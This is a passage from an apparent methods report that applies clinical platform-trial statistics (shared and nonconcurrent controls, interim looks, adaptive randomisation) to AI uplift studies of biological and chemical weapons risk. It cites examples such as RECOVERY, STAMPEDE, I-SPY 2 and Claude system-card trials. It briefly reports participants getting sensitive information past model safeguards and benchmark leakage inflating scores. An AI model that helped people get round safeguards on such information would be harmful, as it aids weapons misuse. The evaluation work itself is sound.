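| One, the same size as a drug arm | 1/2 | 7.8% | 1.7% |

The expected number of errors is 0.1 in every row. Sharing the controls slightly lowers the chance of at least one error but makes several errors at once three to five times as likely. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* reports simulations of two drugs in which the chance of at least one error was 4.7% with the larger control arm and 4.5% with equal arms, compared with 4.9% for independent tests. The FDA generally does not ask for a stricter α when the drugs are distinct, but it usually does for several doses of one drug, which resemble variants of one AI model.

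A shared control arm also makes a study more likely to miss several effects at once, which matters more in tests of dangerous capabilities. If the people working without AI happen to be unusually able, the uplift will look too small for every model in the study. A developer might then clear four models for release because one control group was unrepresentative.

### Dexamethasone in the RECOVERY trial

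RECOVERY was a British platform trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group's *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (2021) compared 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone, a steroid, with 4,321 assigned to usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group had died. After adjustment for age, the death rate in the dexamethasone group was 0.83 times the rate in the usual-care group (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93).

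The control arm was about twice the size of the dexamethasone arm, the ratio the square-root rule gives for four drugs. With that many patients, the standard error of the control group's death rate was only about 0.7 percentage points. For bad luck among the controls alone to explain the 2.8-point gap, their death rate would have had to be about four standard errors too high.

Many of the same usual-care patients also served as controls for hydroxychloroquine and for lopinavir–ritonavir, an HIV treatment. Neither treatment reduced deaths. In the hydroxychloroquine comparison, 27.0% of patients given the drug died, compared with 25.0% of those given usual care. If the death rate among the controls had been unusually high by chance, all three treatments would have tended to look effective. The other two did not, which makes the dexamethasone result more convincing. A separate trial of dexamethasone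 would not have provided this check.

Patients in the usual care group received whatever treatment their doctors would normally have given them, and a few received dexamethasone anyway. The trial therefore estimated the effect of adding the steroid to British hospital care in the spring of 2020, which was more useful to a doctor than the drug's effect in isolation would have been.

### One control group for two Claude models

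Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes the company's tests of the models, reports a small trial of the same kind. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to complete a written planning exercise about biological weapons. One group had only the internet, and each of the other groups also had one of the two models with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

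The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, people with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the same control average, which gave an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower limit but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stricter protections.

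That judgement depended heavily on the control score. If the controls had averaged 22%, the uplift would have been about 2.9 times for Opus 4, above the limit, and 1.9 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic does not define the "±". If it is the standard deviation between people and each group had nine members, a rough 95% interval for the uplift is 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. If it is already a 95% margin around the average, the interval for Opus 4 is wider still. The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but it could not show whether the true uplift was above or below 2.8.

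Reporting uplift as a ratio makes error in the control score matter more. An error of four percentage points is about a sixth of a control score of 25%, but a fifteenth of a model-assisted score of 63%. On the Opus 4 figures, the ratio would be most precise with a control arm about two and a half times as large as the square-root rule suggests.

### What should the control group have?

Anthropic could have correctly reported a different uplift from the same trial by using a different comparison group. People with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as people with the internet, but only 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word does not specify an estimand.

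Comparison with a control group that has no tools would measure the combined effect of the model and every other source of information. The model would be credited with facts that a search engine could have supplied, even though anyone planning serious harm already has the internet.

Most studies of misuse therefore give the control group internet search. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that a model's usefulness should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative. This comparison measures how much the model adds to public information. But ordinary search engines now include AI, so researchers have to remove it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using some. An internet without AI is becoming an artificial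 control condition, like leaving patients untreated in a trial for a disease that doctors routinely treat.

People may also refuse to join a study if they might have to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a METR study of programmers. The people who refuse are probably those who gain most from AI, so without them the estimated speed-up is too small. A shared control arm would help a little, because with four models and the square-root rule, a volunteer has a one in three chance of working without AI, compared with one in two in a typical two-arm study.

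Using an earlier model as the control avoids asking anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, an estimated speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the relevant comparison for a company that uses the older model and is deciding whether to switch.

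An earlier model is a risky baseline for safety decisions if it is the only one. If the first of three successive models gives 1.5 times the internet score, and each later model gives 1.5 times the score of the one before, no single step looks alarming, but the third model gives about 3.4 times the internet score. Anthropic's system card similarly warns that gradual changes on a set of biology questions can mask the crossing of an important threshold.

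An earlier model does have one advantage as a control, because it can act as a kind of placebo. Researchers can put both models behind the same chat window and not tell participants which one they have. They cannot disguise the absence of a chatbot, and expectations can affect results. *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* notes that patients' response to a placebo depends strongly on how likely they think they are to receive one. In the laboratory trial, participants without LLMs became more convinced over six weeks that LLMs would have helped them, while those with LLMs became less convinced that the LLMs helped. Nobody knows how much this affected either group's effort.

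The last choice is whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Comparing the model without safeguards to the internet shows what could happen if someone bypassed them or stole the model. Comparing the model with safeguards to the internet shows what the released product adds, at least for users who do not try very hard to defeat them. Comparing the two versions of the model measures what the safeguards achieve, but a large difference does not prove that the version with safeguards is safe. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

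With a shared control arm, a developer could combine several of these comparisons in one trial. It could recruit one internet-only group as the control, one group with the earlier model, and two groups with the new model, one with safeguards and one without. To compare each AI group with the internet-only group as precisely as the laboratory trial did, the developer would need about 286 people, with 105 in the internet-only group and about 60 in each AI group. Comparisons among the AI groups would be less precise, but all the comparisons would be between people who attempted the same tasks over the same weeks.

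### What biological uplift studies have found

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts two early studies that found no significant uplift with a 2026 study that found a large uplift on computer-based tasks. In the early studies, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants, and the research institute RAND compared 15 teams planning with and without the models available in summer 2023. Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest studies since then, tested an unreleased model with 527 people across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

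| Study | Design | People | Result in biology | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Written tasks, model or internet only | 100 | At most a mild gain in accuracy | Not significant |
| RAND, 2023 models | Team planning, model or internet only | 15 teams | No clear difference in plans | P = 0.64 |
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | Basic laboratory work, model or internet only | 8 | No evidence of uplift | Too small to settle the question |
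| Anthropic, 2025 | Written plans, two models and one control group | 8–10 per group | 2.53 and 1.70 times the control score | Roughly 1.8–3.6 and 1.2–2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based tasks, several models or internet only | 57 | 4.16 times as accurate | 95% interval 2.63–6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks in a laboratory, several models or internet only | 153 | 0.79 times the control completion rate | 95% interval 0.24–2.62 |
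| Gupta and colleagues | Written plans, one model or internet only | 139 in biology | No material uplift | Required significance and a gain of 10% of the scale |

The positive results come from written or computer-based work, and neither laboratory study found a clear effect. But the studies also differ in their models, participants and scoring, so the table cannot show how much of the gap is due to hands-on work. The study by Zhang and colleagues also calls for some caution because only 47 of its 57 participants received a condition at random. The other ten alternated between working with and without LLMs in a fixed order.

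The laboratory trial's result is so imprecise because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, and the low rates they got left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with LLMs did somewhat better on intermediate progress and was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a hierarchical model and estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, though they chose this analysis after they knew the main result.

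Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' notebooks and conversations. They found that in one task many people had failed at a step done entirely on a computer, where the models often gave wrong advice. Of the 77 people with LLMs, only 29 began the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked, whereas the original coding implied 56. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence that a current model would give novices little help.

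The Amazon study shows how researchers can get more controls without recruiting more people. In each domain, one group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another group planned only without the model, and a third planned with it from the start. To estimate how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch, Gupta and colleagues compared the third group with both groups that had planned without it (49 people against 90 in biology). Using both groups as controls reduces the variance of the estimate by about a quarter compared with using only one.

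Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model passed two tests, one for writing plans and one for improving them. These tests are not independent. If the group that worked on both days happened to do badly on the first day, both estimates of uplift would be too high. No group revised its plans without the model, so the second estimate also includes any improvement people would have made with another day of work. Despite this, the model did not meet the standard in biology. It met the standard only in the radiological domain, and after Amazon added protections and tested it again, it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

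### Automated tests

A control group costs much less when no people take part. An evaluator can run an earlier model on the same tasks, with the same tools and instructions, on the day the new model is ready. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in this way on 100 tasks in interpreting experimental data.

If an observation on the control costs c₀ and one on a new model costs c₁, the best ratio of control to new-model observations becomes √(K × c₁/c₀). With four new models and an old one that costs a ninth as much to run, the control should have six times as many observations as each new model, instead of twice as many. This formula assumes that every observation comes from a different person or task. Evaluators usually do something better, which is to run every model on every task and compare the scores task by task. If two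 models' scores vary equally between tasks and have a correlation of r, the variance of their average difference over T tasks is

V = 2σ²(1 − r)/T

With r at 0.7, matching the tasks removes 70% of the variance, because a task that is hard for both models no longer adds noise. For example, on one set of biology questions, Anthropic reports 45% ± 8% for Opus 4 and 41% ± 10% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. If the scores were independent, the four-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Comparing the models question by question could be much more precise. People can't be matched this cleanly, because someone who has done a task once without AI has already learned from it.

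In an automated evaluation, the equivalent of an unlucky control group is an unrepresentative set of tasks. Unusually easy questions raise every model's score. Much of this error cancels when an evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's, but none of it does when the evaluator judges each model against a fixed standard, such as 80% correct.

Comparisons with human experts remain expensive, so developers tend to reuse them. Anthropic compared its models' scores on a set of virology questions with an average expert score of 22.1%, published by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test. Every developer that uses this figure relies on the same panel of experts. If that panel was weaker than virologists in general, many models from competing companies have looked more expert than they were, and rerunning the models would not reveal the error.

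## What goes wrong when a new model is compared with earlier controls?

Control results from people are expensive, so a developer that already has some will want to reuse them. This is especially tempting in platform trials, which keep recruiting controls as treatments are added and dropped. When a treatment enters late, the trial already has data from controls who joined before the new arm opened. Statisticians call these controls nonconcurrent, to distinguish them from concurrent controls, who joined while the arm was open and could have been randomly assigned to it. Using both groups makes the comparison more precise, but anything that changed between the two periods can then look like an effect of the treatment.

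### How a trend turns into an effect

Suppose that 20% of people without AI succeed at a task in the spring. In the autumn, researchers add a new model to the study and randomly assign some people to use it and others to work without AI. Now 35% of the people without AI succeed, perhaps because someone has posted a good tutorial online, and 40% of those using the model do. The true gain is 5 percentage points. If the researchers draw half their controls from each period, the control average is 27.5% and the gain appears to be 12.5 points.

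The bias equals the share of nonconcurrent controls multiplied by the change in the unaided success rate, here 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce it. With 100 people in each of the three groups, adding the spring controls lowers the standard error of the gain from about 6.8 points to 5.8, but the bias is larger than either figure. If the model were useless and its users also succeeded 35% of the time, a test meant to give false positives in 2.5% of studies would give them in about 26%. With 1,000 people per group, it would give them in about 99%, because the standard error would shrink while the bias stayed at 7.5 points.

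Old controls help when little has changed. With 100 people per group, pooling old and new controls gives a smaller typical error as long as the unaided success rate has changed by less than about 7 percentage points. But researchers can't easily tell whether the change is that small, because the difference between two control groups of that size has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

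The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If later recruits are less able or less motivated, fewer of them would succeed unaided, so comparing them with earlier controls makes the new model look less helpful than it is.

### Corrections and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to leave out the spring controls. Anything that affects everyone in the autumn then cancels out of the comparison, and the only drawback is a somewhat less precise estimate.

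Statisticians can recover part of that precision by estimating the change over time. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls*, describe a regression that divides the trial into periods, with a new period whenever an arm enters or leaves:

expected result = η₀ + θₖ + τₛ

Here η₀ is the control group's result in the first period, θₖ is the effect of arm k, and τₛ is the change between the first period and period s. The earlier controls add information only if some other arm was open in both periods.

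Suppose the study also had a group using an older model, and 30% of them succeeded in the spring and 45% in the autumn. The older model's advantage over no AI was 10 points in the spring. If it was still 10 points in the autumn, unaided success in the autumn must have been 35%, which matches the autumn controls. With groups of equal size, the regression gives three quarters of the weight to the autumn controls and one quarter to this indirect estimate. This reduces the variance of the new model's estimated gain by about an eighth, half as much as pooling would.

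The regression assumes the same time trend in every arm. Suppose people have also become better at using AI, so that 55% of the older model's users succeed in the autumn. The indirect estimate of unaided success is then 45%, the regression's combined estimate is 37.5%, and the new model's gain appears to be 2.5 points instead of 5. Whether two trends are equal also depends on the scale used to measure them. A rise from 20% to 35% is 15 points, but on the log-odds scale it equals a rise from 30% to 48%, which is 18 points.

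A network comparison uses the older model as a link. The new model scored 5 points below the older one in the autumn, and the older one scored 10 points above the controls in the spring, so the new model's gain over no AI is −5 + 10 = 5 points. This works even if the study has no autumn controls, for instance because nobody will agree to work without AI. But it works only if the older model's advantage over the controls stayed the same from spring to autumn.

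Dynamic borrowing uses the hierarchical models from basket trials, with time periods in place of diseases. Earlier controls get more weight when their results resemble those of the current controls. The method works when the change between periods is very large, because the old data then get little weight, but it can miss a moderate change. With 20 people in each control group, a rise from 20% to 35% is only about one standard error and would look like chance.

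| Method | What it assumes | Estimated gain if the older model's users improve by 15 points | If they improve by 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling all controls | Unaided success has not changed | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Concurrent controls only | Random assignment was sound | 5 | 5 |
| Adjustment by period | Every arm has the same trend | 5 | 2.5 |
| Network comparison | The older model's advantage has not changed | 5 | −5 |
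| Dynamic borrowing | Similar results mean similar conditions | Between 5 and 12.5 | Between 5 and 12.5 |

Bofill Roig and colleagues tested these approaches, apart from the network comparison, on simulated trials. The regression kept false positives at the intended rate when all arms shared a trend, but not when one or two arms followed a different trend. In a trial with ten treatments whose trends varied randomly around the control group's, the differences averaged out. This averaging is unlikely to help AI studies, because people's growing skill with AI would shift the results of every AI arm in the same direction.

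In tests, the Bayesian Time Machine, which assumes that the trend changes smoothly, gave too many false positives when results jumped at irregular times and the analyst had expected only small changes. A search engine that starts showing AI answers overnight could cause such a jump. Dynamic borrowing cannot make real effects easier to detect if it strictly controls type I errors.

### What the FDA recommends

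In its June 2026 draft guidance, the FDA says the main comparison should generally include only concurrently eligible controls, meaning people who met the drug's entry criteria and could have been assigned to it when they joined. This also excludes some people who joined while the trial was testing the drug, such as patients at a hospital that didn't offer it. If an AI study let only people who passed a background check use a model without safeguards, the comparison for that model should leave out controls who hadn't passed one.

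The agency allows other controls in rare circumstances, such as exploratory early trials or diseases with very few patients. It wants companies to agree on this before the trial begins, so that nobody can bring in old controls after seeing that the current ones did badly. Companies should also plan a correction for changes over time and repeat the analysis with concurrent controls alone. The agency warns that bias can remain even after correction, especially in a long trial or a rapidly changing field.

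By those criteria, most AI studies are poor candidates for an exception. An exception would be easiest to justify for a study that needs scarce specialists, such as practising virologists, and adds a second model a few weeks after the first.

### When the randomisation ratio changes

Comparing an arm with its concurrent controls can also cause bias if the arm stays open over several periods and the proportion of people assigned to it changes between them. Such changes are common. For example, under the square-root rule, adding a third drug raises the number of controls for each person on a given drug from √2 to √3.

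Suppose a study assigns 100 people to use a model and 100 to work without AI in the spring. In the autumn, a second model enters, and the study assigns 100 new people to work without AI and 50 to each model. The first model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points in both periods, from 20% to 25% in the spring and from 35% to 40% in the autumn. Over the whole study, however, 30% of its users succeed, compared with 27.5% of the controls, so its benefit appears to be only 2.5 points. This happens because two thirds of its users took part in the spring, when success rates were lower, compared with half of the controls.

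Stratifying by period removes this bias. Researchers calculate the difference within each period and then average the differences:

estimated gain = Σ wₛ × (model resultₛ − control resultₛ)

The weight wₛ is proportional to 1/(1/nₛ + 1/mₛ), where nₛ and mₛ are the numbers of model users and controls in period s, and the weights add up to one. Bofill Roig and colleagues show in their earlier work on allocation that these weights give the most precise stratified estimate. Here the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The difference is 5 points in each period, so the weighted average is also 5 points. If the model's effect had changed between periods, the average would depend on how many people enrolled in each, and it would be better to report the two results separately.

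### STAMPEDE

STAMPEDE is a platform trial that opened in 2005 to test additions to hormone therapy for advanced prostate cancer. *Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) describes how the trial added the drug abiraterone on 15 November 2011. The new version of the protocol also required every man who joined to have his diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. Radiotherapy, which STAMPEDE had previously only encouraged, became part of standard treatment for men with locally advanced cancer that had not spread, because other trials had shown that it helped them live longer.

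Earlier controls differed from later ones in their treatment and sometimes in how doctors had diagnosed them. Sydes and colleagues decided to compare abiraterone only with controls who joined after abiraterone was added to the trial. The trial had enrolled 2,163 men by the end of March 2011, and about two in seven had gone to the control group, so this excluded more than 600 controls. The abiraterone comparison included 1,917 men, according to *Abiraterone acetate plus prednisolone for metastatic patients starting hormone therapy*. On a simple count of patients, adding 600 earlier controls would have reduced the variance by only about a fifth, which seems too little to justify the risk of bias.

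The trial also avoided the problem of changing ratios. It assigned as many men to abiraterone as to the control group, while keeping two controls for every man on each of the older treatments. The older comparisons could therefore continue without bias from the addition of abiraterone.

Docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, had been in the trial from the start. *Adding abiraterone or docetaxel to long-term hormone therapy for prostate cancer* compares the drug directly with abiraterone. The comparison could include only the 566 men assigned to one or the other while the trial was recruiting for both, from November 2011 to March 2013, and the trial was not designed to recruit enough patients for this. A platform trial of AI models would face the same limit if each model were available for only a few months.

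*Addition of docetaxel, zoledronic acid, or both to first-line long-term hormone therapy* reports that docetaxel increased median survival by ten months. According to *Abiraterone acetate plus prednisolone with or without enzalutamide*, the results for docetaxel and abiraterone then contributed to a change in standard care for cancer that had spread. STAMPEDE's own results had therefore helped to make its earlier controls out of date.

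### Why AI controls go out of date faster

Standard care in STAMPEDE changed over years, but developers replace AI models within months. The internet also changes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that search engines and websites already contained much more AI-generated material than in 2023. After a day of working without a chatbot, participants can also use one at home much more easily than patients could obtain an experimental drug.

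People are also getting better at using AI. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from a model at first but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use AI. Another said that repeating a study with the same people six months later would give different results because they would know the tools better.

These changes don't affect every arm equally. AI answers in search results help the control group, while practice with chatbots mainly helps the groups with AI. Correcting for a single common trend is therefore risky, and concurrent controls are safer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends measuring participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups, and balancing the groups on that skill.

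Old control results are still worth keeping because they help researchers estimate how much all AI since 2023 has added to people's abilities. That estimate depends on what people could do with the internet of 2023, which researchers can't measure with a control group recruited today. This is a different estimand from the effect of one new model, and researchers should report it separately.

### METR's experiments with programmers

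Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, from software projects they already worked on. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal probability. The tasks done without AI were concurrent controls, because the same people did them over the same months as the tasks where AI was allowed.

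Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The study is good evidence about skilled people using the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects they knew well. Even on the "no AI" tasks, programmers could use search engines that rely on AI.

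METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). In the first experiment, AI had slowed programmers down. METR thinks some improvement since then is likely, but regards these data as only very weak evidence of its size.

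The main difficulty was programmers' reluctance to work without AI. Even among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to the "no AI" condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. And programmers who did something else while an AI agent worked found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

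Concurrent controls can't correct for tasks that never enter the study. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 60% on the other half, and all the tasks are equally long. The average saving is 35%. If the programmer keeps half of the tasks with the larger saving out of the study, the study will find an average of about 27%, even if it randomises the rest carefully.

METR therefore began to redesign the experiment. More people might accept the "no AI" condition if studies were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Assigning each person to work with or without AI throughout would make participants less selective about tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task would stop participants from choosing, but would make the study less realistic. METR took this approach in its later pilot with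 Claude Fable 5.

METR is also considering surveys, but these ask people to compare their present work with a remembered or imagined past. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. There is good reason to distrust the size of these estimates, because the trial found that programmers slowed down in spring 2025 while believing they had become faster. However, the trial measured speed rather than value, and its programmers were not the survey's respondents. METR's own staff, who knew about such errors, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

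### Participants who come back and models that don't

Researchers can save on recruitment by inviting earlier participants to return. Drug trials sometimes allow this after a washout period, which gives the first drug time to leave the body. A washout period would not make participants in an AI study forget how to do a laboratory procedure or write a good prompt.

*Evolving Longitudinal Patient Histories and Re-enrollment in Master Protocol Trials* (Wan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how to analyse such data. Its example is SIMPLIFY, which tested whether people with cystic fibrosis could safely stop either of two older treatments. Patients using both could join the substudy of one and later that of the other, and about 58% of them did. The trial randomised returning patients again, which allowed a fair comparison among them whatever their reasons for returning. But two results from one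 person are not independent, so the analysis will understate the uncertainty unless it accounts for the connection between them.

People who have already done a task remain experienced even if they are randomised again, so including them can understate a model's effect on novices. Suppose a model raises success from 20% to 40% among first-time participants, but only from 60% to 64% among people who have already done the task. A study with equal numbers of each would find an average gain of 12 points, although novices gain 20. Researchers can report the two groups separately or give returning participants a new task. When STAMPEDE closed an arm, it offered a few men who had only just joined that arm the chance to be randomised again, but nobody could count twice in the same comparison.

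Old models are often harder to bring back than earlier participants, because companies withdraw or change them. If a company changes a model for all users at once during a study, the study can still fairly estimate the effect of access to a changing product. But if only some users get the change, people in the same arm are receiving different treatments.

Losing the old model also makes the statistical corrections less useful. Both period adjustment and network comparisons need an arm that is open before and after the new one enters. If the developer withdraws the old model on the day it releases the new one, the earlier controls contribute nothing to the regression. The specialists interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want providers to keep fixed versions available throughout a study. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and store, could serve as the continuing arm without a provider's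 help.

### Automated tests and leaked questions

Most of these problems disappear when no people take part. There are no participants to refuse the control arm, and a model doesn't get better at a task through practice unless someone trains it further or lets it keep notes. An evaluator who can still run the old model doesn't need nonconcurrent controls. Old scores are risky to use because the tools, time limits or grading may have changed since someone recorded them, but they are the only option if the old model is no longer available.

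Rerunning the old model does not correct for leakage, which occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Leakage becomes more likely the longer a test has been public, so newer models tend to benefit most. Suppose two models can each answer half of a set of questions by their own ability, but the newer one has also memorised the answers to a fifth of the set, half of which it could already answer. Even if both are run on the same day, the newer model will score 60% and the older one 50%, although neither is more capable.

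Evaluators can check for this by giving both models new, unpublished questions that test the same abilities as the old ones. If the newer model's lead disappears, leakage is a likely explanation. Keeping questions private also helps, but a developer that repeatedly uses a private test to choose between versions of a model can still end up fitting the model to the test.

Leakage can also distort studies with people. Becker and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which programmers with AI finished a simple web server 56% faster. Training data probably contain many similar programs, which may have given the AI an unfair advantage over people. Their own study used real tasks that the programmers had not yet completed, so a model was much less likely to have seen the solutions.

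## How can models be added, dropped or promoted while testing continues?

Researchers running a platform trial repeatedly decide which treatments to continue, drop or send on to larger trials. They have to write the rules in advance, because results usually look good at some point during a study, and researchers without rules could choose to stop then. A developer faces similar decisions when it tests several versions of a model and releases one.

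### Looking at the results early

An interim analysis is a planned look at the results before a study ends. If the evidence for an effect is already strong, researchers can stop an arm for success. If the arm has little chance of showing an effect by the end, they can stop it for futility and give its remaining places to another treatment.

Every extra look at the data is another opportunity for a type I error. If a model makes no difference to people's work, and researchers call it effective when the P value is below 0.05, a single look at the end carries a 5% risk of a type I error. If they also look halfway, there is a 5% chance of an error at the first look and a 3.3% chance that the first look gives no error but the second does, so the total risk is 8.3%. The second look adds less than 5 percentage points because half of its data were also in the first. With five equally spaced looks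 the risk is 14%, with ten it is 19%, and it approaches 100% if researchers keep recruiting and testing until they get a significant result.

The remedy is to divide α among the looks. Burdon and colleagues mention two common ways of doing this, the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. For five looks, the P value has to be below these thresholds:

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
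|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Fifth | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall risk of a type I error | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock boundaries make it easier to stop early than O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which make an early stop very difficult but keep the final threshold close to what it would be without interim looks. Stopping an arm for futility doesn't cause type I errors, since nobody declares an abandoned arm effective, but it does cause some effective arms to be missed.

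The FDA recommends that an independent committee review the interim results and apply the rules. A shared control arm makes it harder to keep those results from everyone else. Suppose a developer publishes the results for one model, including a 20% success rate among the controls, while a second model is still in the study. Staff who know that 30% of the second model's users and the controls combined have succeeded can then work out that the rate among the second model's users is 40%, if the two groups are the same size. The FDA suggests limiting access to such combined figures, because people who know how an arm is doing may recruit or treat participants differently.

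### Assigning more people to the better arms

Researchers can also use response-adaptive randomisation, which assigns more of the new participants to the arms that are doing well. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025) traces the method to bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. In Berry's smallest example, doctors choose between two treatments for each of four patients in turn, and for each treatment every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Doctors who ignore the results as they arrive will succeed with 50% of patients on average. The best adaptive plan succeeds with 56%, and with 100 patients it succeeds with 65%. Doctors who knew from the start which treatment was better would succeed with 67%.

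The best plan for a bandit problem involves hardly any randomisation, so trials use a compromise. Norwood, Yau and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, give a popular formula:

share of new participants for arm a = ρₐ^ψ / Σ ρ^ψ

ρₐ is the current probability that arm a is the best one, the sum covers all the arms, and ψ is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how strongly the shares respond to these probabilities. If three arms have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, then ψ = 1 gives them exactly those shares, ψ = 0 gives them a third each, and ψ = 0.5 gives them 52%, 28% and 20%. A high ψ can leave an arm that had unlucky early results with so small a share that researchers never learn it was good. When the shares change, time trends can also bias the comparison unless the analysis allows for them.

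Berry's main argument for adaptive randomisation is that patients in a trial deserve good treatment as much as those who fall ill after it ends. This argument is persuasive for cancer trials but has little force in AI studies, where participants are no worse off for having used the weaker chatbot. Adaptive randomisation in AI studies therefore has to be justified by what researchers learn from it.

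### I-SPY 2

I-SPY 2, which ran in its original form from 2010 to 2022, tested drugs that people with early breast cancer took before surgery. The endpoint was a complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remained in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery. Doctors sorted patients into eight subtypes using hormone receptors, the protein HER2 and a genetic test. Since a drug might suit several subtypes, the researchers also defined ten signatures, which are combinations of subtypes that could become a drug's stated use.

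Each new patient usually had a 20% chance of joining the control arm. Otherwise, an algorithm favoured the drugs that were doing best in her subtype. The researchers updated the probabilities every month. Waiting for surgery would have slowed these updates, so they also used MRI scans from weeks 3 and 12 to predict how patients would respond, as *Multi-platform biomarkers of response to an immune checkpoint inhibitor* describes.

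A drug left the trial when it reached its maximum number of patients, when it had little chance of success in any signature, or when it "graduated". *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer* gives the rule for graduation, which was at least an 85% predicted chance of beating the control in a hypothetical later trial of 300 patients, in at least one signature. The calculation averages over everything the true response rates might be:

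predicted chance = ∫ P(later trial succeeds | θ) × p(θ | data so far) dθ

where θ stands for the true response rates on the drug and the control. The drug neratinib graduated in patients whose tumours had HER2 but no hormone receptors, with an estimated response rate of 56% against 33% for the control. If those rates were exactly right, a 300-patient trial would succeed about 98% of the time. But if the 23-point difference has a standard error of 10 points, which is plausible for a small arm, the predicted chance is only about 85%. The rule therefore takes account of both the size of an effect and how well researchers know it, whereas a P value only tests whether the effect is zero.

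According to Berry, who designed the trial, nine of its 23 treatments graduated, and four of those have since been approved for some form of breast cancer. We can't confirm from this record that the 85% figure was accurate, because the approvals did not come from the hypothetical trial in the rule. Neratinib, for example, was approved after a trial that tested an extra year of treatment following other therapy. Berry also used a lenient definition of a false positive, counting a graduation as wrong only if the drug helped nobody in the signature. Under that definition, an evaluator could recommend an AI model for "professional work" and be counted as correct even if the model helped only accountants.

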